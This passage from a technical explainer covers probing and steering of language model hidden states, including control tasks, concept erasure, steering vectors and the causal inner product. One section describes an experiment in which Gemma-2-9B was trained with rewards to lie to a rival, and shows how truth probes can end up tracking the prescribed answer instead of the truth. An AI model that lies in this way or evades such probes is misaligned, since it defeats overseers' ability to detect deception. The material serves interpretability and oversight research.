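| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe did nearly as well on random tags. This is a good argument for linear probes, although the linear probe's 71% on random tags shows that they can memorise a lot too. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

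That explanation also points to a weakness in the method. The tags are random, but each word always has the same one, so hidden states can help a probe predict the tag because they usually reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The paper's own probing method scored 74% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had indicated the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed another measure, which accounts for the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, such as the number of training examples.

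Control tasks are more informative when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they evidently detected more than position.

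### Correlated concepts

If the hidden state also contains a second concept that tends to accompany the label, a probe may rely on that concept, and random labels cannot expose this. Suppose that 90% of the French texts in a training set are about men, but only 10% of the English ones are. The subject's sex is then evidence about the language, and a probe that predicts the language as well as possible will use it. A male subject adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of French, and a female subject subtracts the same amount.

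Now take a French text whose language signal alone gives log-odds of 1, a probability of 73%. The probe will give it a 96% probability of being French if it is about a man, but only 23% if it is about a woman. The "French direction" is partly a male direction. Held-out texts from the same collection will not reveal this, because they have the same imbalance. The remedy is to include equally many texts about men in both languages, which reduces the extra term to zero. (Even then, the best direction depends on how hidden states vary within each language.)

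Balancing the data isn't always possible. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary model that uses only two verb forms, the plural "walk" and the singular "goes". The choice of verb then reveals whether the subject is singular or plural, so a probe for number could rely entirely on the difference in meaning between walking and going, and no data from that model would show the mistake.

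### A probe that learned a stand-in for truth

Jayabahu deliberately produced a correlation of this kind. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The prompt also assigns the two answers to random letters, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing the same letter. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from the last layer in conversations with allies was then tested on conversations with rivals, where its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

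With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so training a probe for one is identical to training a probe for the other. With a rival they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 as a truth detector scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, which was also the answer the model gave. Its low score for truth doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

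When Jayabahu trained new probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, they scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still linearly readable. But these probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probes may have found only a copy of the input. In a version where an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in that version reliably lied to rivals.

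Identical training labels do not determine which of the two concepts a probe will follow. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes trained on allies still detected the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. High held-out accuracy does not show which concept a probe follows either. In one variant of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a newly trained probe with one carried over from another prompt. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

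### Erasing what a probe can read

A probe may also detect a concept that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then fed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. Removing any directions may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

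BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly. Three of the six properties they tested show the range:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

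Probes could detect all three properties, but erasing the starts of phrases did not hurt word prediction. The word-prediction layer evidently did not use that information, although earlier layers may have. In this experiment, BERT was given the word it had to predict, which makes the task unusually easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. This small effect is a reason not to call phrase boundaries unused in general.

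Erasing a concept is uninformative when the concept occupies too many dimensions. To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why it is inadequate to remove only the direction that a single probe found, which is a common shortcut. Suppose that the hidden state is (y, y), so that it contains the label twice, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the information is still there, and doesn't change if it uses the second.

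Jiang found both patterns in small networks. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe did as well as before. On another task, which required tracking whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones, removing the direction from a pretrained model barely reduced accuracy. The results were clearer with repeated erasure, after which two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

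Erasure therefore adds partial causal evidence to a probe. If it does much more damage than the random control, the model was using something in the erased subspace, but this may be a correlated concept. In the unbalanced collection above, erasing everything that predicts French would also erase "male". Linear erasure can also leave information behind. Guerner and colleagues tested a different linear method, LEACE. Their measure breaks the correlations by combining one part of a hidden state with the remainder of another. LEACE removed about three quarters of the information about singular and plural in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, and 57% of the information about grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. They could not determine whether correlations or non-linear encoding accounted for the rest.

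### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues distinguish exactly between forming a linear representation and using it. A model has formed one if some linear function of the hidden state predicts the feature with an average error within a chosen tolerance. By this standard, black and white in Othello-GPT would count as linearly represented at a tolerance of 30% but not at 10%. Once the researcher has fixed the tolerance and ruled out stand-ins for the label, a successful probe shows that the model has formed a linear representation.

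To show that a model uses a concept, an experiment has to change the concept's representation and produce the corresponding change in the output. Erasure doesn't do this because, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) notes, it removes information without giving the concept a new value. BERT's errors after part-of-speech information is erased show that it needed something in the erased directions, but not that changing a noun's representation into a verb's would make it predict a verb.

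Nanda and colleagues met the stricter requirement in Othello-GPT, where adding the probe's vectors to the hidden states changed the predicted moves to ones that were legal on the altered board. Late in the game, the network often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, though editing the board still changed its moves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways of finding a legal move, only some of which rely on the board that the probe reads.

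## Steering vectors: evidence from adding a vector to hidden states

Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board by adding vectors that their probe had already found. Most steering experiments do not start from a probe. Researchers compute a vector v from a few prompts, or search for one that works, then add it to the hidden states while the model writes and judge it by the resulting text. If adding a vector makes film reviews more positive, the experiment shows that the vector affects the model's output, which a probe alone cannot show, but it does not establish that the model represents sentiment as that direction.

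### Layer, tokens and strength

Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + a·v, where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength. A negative value of a reverses the direction. The experimenter must choose the layer, the tokens and the strength, usually by trying many values.

Steering tends to work best when the vector is added in the first half of the model or near its middle. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. The vector worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers,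 the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already processed the relevant information.

Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start of the prompt. Turner and colleagues found that later positions gave stronger steering, but that changing the last token's hidden state reliably produced broken syntax.

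If the strength is too low, the probabilities change but the text may not. Suppose the log-odds of "wonderful" against "terrible" after "The film was" are −2, and each unit of strength a adds 0.5. Considering only these two words, the probability of "wonderful" rises from 12% to 18% at a = 1, so "terrible" is still more likely. The words become equally likely only at a = 4.

If the strength is too high, the added vector outweighs the information from the text. Suppose two hidden states are at right angles, (3, 4) and (4, −3), and we add 100 times the vector (1, 0) to both. The results, (103, 4) and (104, −3), have a cosine of 0.998, so the later layers receive almost the same direction whatever the prompt was. In practice, the output degenerates. For example, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes models that repeat a single token indefinitely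 when researchers push internal features to extreme values.

The range between these extremes can be surprisingly wide. Turner and colleagues got coherent, angry text from GPT-2-XL by adding a vector nearly ten times as long as the original hidden state. They estimated that about 90% of the resulting hidden state came from the vector and the rest from the prompt.

### Three ways to find the vector

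The simplest method needs one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at each token position in one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They then added each resulting vector at the corresponding position of the user's prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

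The choice of what to subtract matters. When Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank prompt from "Love" instead of "Hate", the vector did not work, perhaps because the hidden state for "Love" also reflects many things unrelated to affection, most of which subtracting "Hate" would remove. Even with a contrasting prompt, a vector built from a single pair is unreliable. They tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and some of these failed on another model. "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL abusive but had no such effect on Llama-13B.

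Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages over many pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i)]

This equals the average hidden state of the positive prompts minus that of the negative ones, which is why many papers call it the mean difference. Averaging helps because it can cancel differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose sentiment contributes (2, 0) to every difference, while incidental wording contributes (0, 3) in one pair and (0, −3) in another. Each difference alone points 56 degrees away from the sentiment direction, but their average is exactly (2, 0). Averaging cannot remove differences that all the pairs share, so if every positive review is also longer than its negative partner, v will include length.

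Panickssery and colleagues reduced this risk with multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final letter, "A" or "B", one of which stands for the behaviour they wanted. That letter has to vary between questions, because if it were always "A", the vector would also contain the difference between "A" and "B".

The third method drops the comparison and searches for v directly. The experimenter collects prompts x with desired continuations y, such as favourable reviews, and looks for the v that maximises

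Σ log P(y | x, with v added)

Gradient descent finds v by repeatedly adjusting its numbers by small amounts that make the desired continuations more probable, while the model stays fixed. This tends to produce stronger effects, but the results are harder to interpret. According to Turner and colleagues, Subramani and colleagues used such a search in 2022 to find vectors that made a model reproduce particular sentences almost perfectly. Few people would conclude that the model had a direction for each of those sentences before the search.

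### Scoring sentiment

When the possible answers are known in advance, the natural measure of a vector's effect is the change in log-odds. For a question with one positive and one negative answer, this is the change in log [P(positive)/P(negative)] when the vector is added. Changes in raw probability are harder to compare because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless reported average probabilities. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for corrigibility (the willingness to let developers change the model) raised the average probability of corrigible answers from 57% to 83%. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the average probability of sycophantic answers from 63% to 60%.

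Researchers need a judge to score free text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. Turner and colleagues gave two models the beginnings of film reviews, steered them to continue with the opposite sentiment, and used a separate sentiment classifier to count the successes. They also measured disfluency as perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

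| Model and direction | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Every success rate rose, but the rates would also rise if the vector made the model ignore the review. A model that wrote positive text 56% of the time regardless of the prompt would succeed 56% of the time when steered toward positive text and 44% of the time when steered toward negative text. OPT's results are almost exactly these. Only a total above 100% across the two directions would rule out this explanation, and LLaMA-3's total is 93.7%. The continuations remained related to the reviews, though less closely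 than before, so ignoring the review probably doesn't fully explain the increases.

### Random vectors and side effects

Adding a random vector of the same length helps to separate the two explanations. If this raises the success rate as much as adding v does, the gain comes from disturbing the model, not from anything specific to v. Turner and colleagues ran such a control on GPT-2-XL for their anger vector. At low strength, the random vector had little visible effect on the text, although it changed the next-word probabilities more in total than the anger vector did. This is good evidence that the anger vector's effect was specific, but it does not settle the film-review result, which involved other models and another vector.

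A random direction may also be too weak a control, since ordinary hidden states may hardly vary along it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter control, which shuffles the labels before computing the mean difference. This vector still comes from real hidden states but has no systematic relation to the concept.

Side effects matter because the intervention notion requires a vector to change one concept without changing others. A vector that makes a review positive but ungrammatical therefore fails the definition. In early work, Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector had a negligible effect on factual questions, and Panickssery and colleagues concluded that their vectors did not significantly affect general knowledge.

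The second conclusion seems too favorable. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the correct answer out of two, where guessing gives 0.50. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Subtracting the vector for hallucination (making things up) lowered the score to 0.57, which removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Most of the other vectors lowered the score less, and several raised it slightly.

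Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, with eleven metrics on two Gemma-2 models from 2024. The results below are for the smaller model on English prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the desired concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
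| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Optimised vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Steering with the mean difference reduced relevance and fluency almost as much as it increased expression of the concept. On prompts in four other languages, it increased the concept by the same amount, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. In both models, side effects generally grew with steering strength, and no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction without also causing more side effects overall. Some weak vectors improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that those vectors also contained other concepts, since the effect of noise should not depend on the vector's sign.

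### Variation between examples

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still have the opposite effect on many prompts. For example, if a vector raises the log-odds of a positive answer by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other half, the average gain is 1.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of variation in 2024 when they tested mean-difference vectors on many datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that the effect in their tests often varied between examples, and on some it was negligible or counterproductive. Some behaviours could not be steered, and vectors often failed to generalise when the prompts changed.

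Braun looked for the causes of unreliable steering in 36 such datasets, again using mean differences. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the hidden states of positive and negative examples were well separated along v. He concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That would be evidence against linear representation for those behaviours, but a poor set of pairs could also produce scattered differences and a poor vector even if a good one existed.

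Steering results still vary with newer models and methods. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Bad combinations strongly affected behaviours the experimenters had not meant to change. A result for steering sentiment in one model is therefore weak evidence about steering honesty in the same model, or sentiment in another.

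### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a steering vector works well on every prompt and has no side effects, it may not be the only one that does. Suppose a model's hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and its log-odds of positive against negative text are x + y. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the hidden state raises the log-odds by 1, even though the first two vectors are at right angles. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to a steering vector doesn't change its effect on the log-odds, because the sum of its coordinates stays the same.

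Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. They approximate the effect of a small change at one layer on the scores of all possible next words, the logits o:

o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·J·v

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of h. If J·u = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v plus any multiple of u has the same effect as v. This gives infinitely many vectors that cannot be distinguished by testing the output. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

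Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering at this layer can affect the output. The result also relies on the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the steering strength increases. But none of these assumptions guarantees that a suitable u exists. A language model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand hidden coordinates, so every direction could affect the logits. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and u must have no effect on the output for any of the prompts.

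To support the missing step, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many dimensions matter by measuring how the hidden states of 200 prompts vary. However, 200 hidden states can span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, so the estimate would be low regardless of what the later layers did. Later layers may also respond to directions along which the hidden states do not vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without variation are the ones later layers ignore.

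Their experiments support only a weaker claim. For each of five traits, including sentiment, they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector at right angles to it. They then compared the text generated with this sum to the text generated with v alone. They measured the gap in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything under 0.2 as negligible. For sentiment, the average gap over ten random vectors was 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B.

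Two outputs can have similar sentiment but different logits. In another test, where the random vector was as long as v, steering Llama towards positive sentiment moved its logits by a distance of 88, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 62. For Qwen the distances were 68 and 63. These random vectors clearly did not satisfy J·u = 0. Also, v plus a vector at right angles to it still contains all of v, so we would expect similar sentiment even if v were the only direction that affected sentiment.

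Comparing vectors from separate methods avoids this problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath also computed the direction along which the hidden states from the same prompts varied most. For sentiment in Llama, this direction was 123 degrees from the mean difference, yet the texts steered with the two vectors differed in sentiment by only 0.19. Such a small gap would be striking if each vector had a large effect on its own, but it could also mean that neither changed sentiment much.

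Work with other materials gives better evidence that successful steering doesn't justify speaking of *the* direction for a concept. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers extract from prompts with worked examples of a task and which can make a model perform that task. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. However, no one has proved that no test of the output could ever single out one direction.

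### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Researchers can also find out what a steering vector contains by breaking it into parts with known meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and label each one by the texts in which it is active. If a steering vector for positive sentiment works because it contains the model's representation of positive sentiment, the matching feature should be among the steering vector's largest parts.

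In the 2026 conference paper *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla ran this test on 950 concepts, mostly from the steering benchmark AxBench, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, which was not significantly better than chance. Vectors from gradient training changed the output most but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed without training aligned with some features, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

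This complete failure may be due as much to the autoencoder as to the vectors. The test assumes that the autoencoder's dictionary contains the model's real units of meaning and that their labels are right. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a technical difficulty. An autoencoder learns from ordinary hidden states, but a steering vector is a difference between hidden states, which looks quite different. "Love" minus "Hate" should contain a negative amount of hatred, but the autoencoder can only add features, not subtract them. The result is therefore a strong reason not to assume that a steering vector matches a labelled feature, but a weaker reason to believe that the vector contains no representation of the concept.

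*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result that does not depend on autoencoders. Some function vectors steered a model with over 90% accuracy, but multiplying them by the unembedding vectors gave an incoherent list of words. The researchers tried non-linear probes on ten such cases and found relevant structure in five. No method they used found it in the other five. The paper suggests that these vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than the answer.

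### What the model does without the vector

Turner and colleagues argue that successful steering is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that models "use" information about the feature. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that such interventions confirm that the network uses these representations to make decisions. Steering does provide causal evidence. If adding v makes reviews more positive and adding a suitable control vector does not, adding v is sufficient to change the sentiment at that layer and strength, on prompts like those in the test.

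But successful steering does not show that the model normally uses that direction. In the earlier example, the model's log-odds are x + y. If y is always 0 in ordinary text, all the information about sentiment is in x. Adding (0, 1) would still raise the log-odds by 1, just as adding (1, 0) would, and no test of the steered output could reveal that y never varies in ordinary text. Real experiments can easily create hidden states that do not occur in normal use, especially when the added vector is ten times as long as the hidden state.

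Researchers have to look at unsteered runs to connect a steering vector to a model's normal operation. Panickssery and colleagues did this for a few passages by computing the cosine between their vectors and each token's hidden state. The refusal vector had a positive cosine with the hidden states for "I cannot help" and a negative one with those for a phrase about hacking into a friend's account. So the hidden states varied along that vector in a sensible way without anyone adding it. But this is a measurement, not an intervention, so, as with a probe, the variation could accompany refusal without contributing to it.

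## The proof that the three notions can coincide

Park and colleagues prove a connection between word differences, probes and steering vectors in the last layer of a language model. If the differences between paired words are parallel, their shared direction works as a probe for the concept that distinguishes the words in each pair. Multiplying that direction by a certain matrix gives a vector that steers the concept without affecting others. In general, the steering vector and the probe point in different directions.

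A model with two dimensions and four words is enough to follow each step. These are its unembedding vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The two causally separable concepts are sex, written W, and language, written Z.

### A probe without training

Park and colleagues call γ_W the unembedding representation of a concept W if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. In the example, queen − king and reine − roi are both (1, 0), so γ_W is (1, 0). For language, roi − king and reine − queen are both (1, 1), so γ_Z is (1, 1).

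To see why γ_W is a probe, divide the softmax formula for "queen" by the one for "king". Both have the same denominator, which cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ·γ_W

Here α is the positive multiple for this pair, which is 1 in the example. The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the context vector, as the measurement notion requires. For instance, if λ is (2, 1), the log-odds are 2 for "queen" against "king" and 3 for "roi" against "king". We can get this probe by subtracting one row of the unembedding table from another, without fitting a classifier.

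The equation holds for one pair of words at a time, and α can vary between pairs, although the direction is the same for all of them. If actress − actor were (3, 0), the same context vector would give log-odds of 6 for "actress" against "actor". As a result, the log-odds that the next word is female rather than male may not be exactly linear in λ. For example, a vocabulary could consist of "king" and "actor", both at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0) and "actress" at (3, 0). Moving λ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) then raises the log-odds of a female word by 2.4, and the next step of the same size raises them by 2.9.

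A trained probe may also differ from γ_W because it can pick up correlations between concepts in its training texts, whereas γ_W depends only on the word vectors. Park and colleagues suggest that γ_W might therefore be viewed as an ideal probe.

### The conditions for pure steering

Steering changes the context vector, so Park and colleagues give a second definition for differences between context vectors. They consider pairs of context vectors, λ₀ and λ₁, that meet two conditions. First, a female word must be more probable under λ₁ than under λ₀. Second, among words of the same sex, the probability of a French word must be the same under both vectors, and so must the probability of every other concept that is causally separable from sex. If all such differences λ₁ − λ₀ are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is the embedding representation, λ_W.

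Whatever the starting point, adding v to the context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v·(1, 0) and those of "roi" against "king" by v·(1, 1). The definition therefore comes down to

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every causally separable concept Z

In the example, the two numbers in λ_W must add up to 0, and the first must be positive. The pure steering direction for sex is therefore (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the probe direction (1, 0). The table compares the two directions when λ starts at (0, 0), where all four words are equally likely.

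| Vector added | king | queen | roi | reine | Log-odds of female | Log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2·(1, 0) | 1.4% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 77.6% | 2 | 2 |
| 2·(1, −1) | 6.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 44.0% | 2 | 0 |

Adding the probe direction makes a female word more likely, but mostly by making "reine" more likely, while "queen" becomes less likely. So a probe can measure a concept perfectly and still be a poor steering vector, even in a model where everything is linear.

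Park and colleagues prove the general statement. Under the intervention notion, adding more of λ_W to any context vector steadily raises the probability of the female word in each pair without changing the choice between an English word and its French counterpart.

The two conditions determine the direction of λ_W only if there are enough concepts. In d dimensions, the theorem requires d − 1 other concepts, each causally separable from W, whose directions together with γ_W span the whole space. For LLaMA-2 7B, that is 4,095 other concepts. With fewer, several directions meet the conditions. If all four words in the example had a third coordinate of 0, adding (1, −1, 5) would have the same effect as adding (1, −1, 0). Venkatesh and Kurapath make the corresponding argument for earlier layers, where different steering vectors can have effects that no test of the output can distinguish.

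### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The 45 degrees between the probe and the steering vector depend on the choice of coordinates, which the model's predictions do not determine. Suppose we replace all the vectors as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A^(−T)λ(x)

A is any invertible matrix, meaning a table of numbers that transforms vectors in a way another matrix can undo. A^(−T) is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped, and β is any fixed vector. The new dot product for a word y is the old one, λ·γ(y), plus the dot product of A^(−T)λ with β. This extra term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

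For example, we could replace each word vector (x, y) with (x − y, y) and each context vector (a, b) with (a, a + b). Or we could use (x + 9y, y) for words and (a, b − 9a) for contexts. The predictions are the same in all three versions, but the angles are not:

| | Original | x − y | x + 9y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between γ_W and γ_Z | 45° | 90° | 6° |
| Angle between γ_W and λ_W | 45° | 0° | 84° |
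| Probability of a female word after adding 2λ_W to (0, 0) | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The dot product of λ_W and γ_W is 1 in every version. Because it is positive, the angle between the two vectors is always less than 90 degrees. An angle of 84 degrees between an exact probe direction and an exact steering direction is therefore not evidence against the theory.

### The causal inner product

Since the predictions do not provide a way to measure angles, Park and colleagues choose one that reflects meaning. An inner product is a generalisation of the dot product, ⟨u, v⟩ = u·(Mv), where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If M leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the ordinary dot product. A causal inner product is one for which

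⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0

whenever W and Z are causally separable. In other words, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

For the four words, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) has this property. To apply a matrix to a vector, we take the dot product of each row with the vector, so M turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The dot product of (0, 1) with (1, 0) is 0, as required.

Applying the same matrix to the probe direction for sex, (1, 0), gives (1, −1), the pure steering direction. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product always maps γ_W to λ_W, up to length, provided there are enough causally separable concepts. In their proof, (Mγ_W)·γ_W is positive because it is the squared length of γ_W under the new inner product, and (Mγ_W)·γ_Z is 0 because sex and language are at right angles under that product. These are the two conditions for a pure steering vector, and only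 one direction meets them.

The three notions coincide in the sense that the differences between word vectors give the probe directly, and applying M to the probe gives the steering vector. In ordinary coordinates, the probe and the steering vector point the same way only if γ_W is at right angles, under the ordinary dot product, to the direction of every causally separable concept.

Alternatively, we can change the coordinates so that they become the same, as in the x − y version above, and then use one vector for both purposes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines an attribute's direction by its steering effect and then uses it, with a threshold, to decide whether a word has the attribute. The shared coordinates justify this step, which would need a separate justification in a model's original coordinates.

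### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

Building M from its definition would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent whenever W and Z are causally separable, where γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The proof only needs the two products to be uncorrelated.

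In the example, λ_Z is (0, 1). For each word, λ_W·γ is 1 if the word is female and 0 if it is male, and λ_Z·γ is 1 if it is French and 0 if it is English. Half of the words in each language are female, so knowing a word's language doesn't help predict its sex. The assumption is about words drawn from the vocabulary, so it can hold even if French texts are mostly about men.

Because λ_W is Mγ_W, the covariance of the two dot products is γ_W·(M Cov(γ) Mγ_Z), where Cov(γ) is the table of covariances of the unembedding vectors. The assumption makes this 0. If M is the inverse of Cov(γ), the expression simplifies to γ_W·(Mγ_Z), which is 0 by the definition of a causal inner product. The inverse covariance therefore meets both requirements, and Park and colleagues use it as their estimate:

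M = Cov(γ)^(−1)

The covariance matrix of the four words has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), which is 4 times the matrix above. Applying the inverse to (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is again in the pure steering direction.

Other choices of M are possible. In two dimensions, a symmetric matrix has three free numbers, and requiring a right angle between sex and language leaves two of them free. In d dimensions, d numbers remain free, one for each concept in a set that spans the space. Park and colleagues collect these numbers in a diagonal matrix D and set them all to 1, but acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D.

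This choice does not affect the steering direction, since every causal inner product maps (1, 0) to a positive multiple of (1, −1), but it does affect comparisons with steps that combine concepts. For example, the step from "king" to "reine" changes both sex and language. Under the inverse covariance, the angle between this step and the sex step is 45 degrees. If we chose D to make the language step twice as long as the sex step, the angle would be 63 degrees. A reported similarity between two overlapping concepts therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

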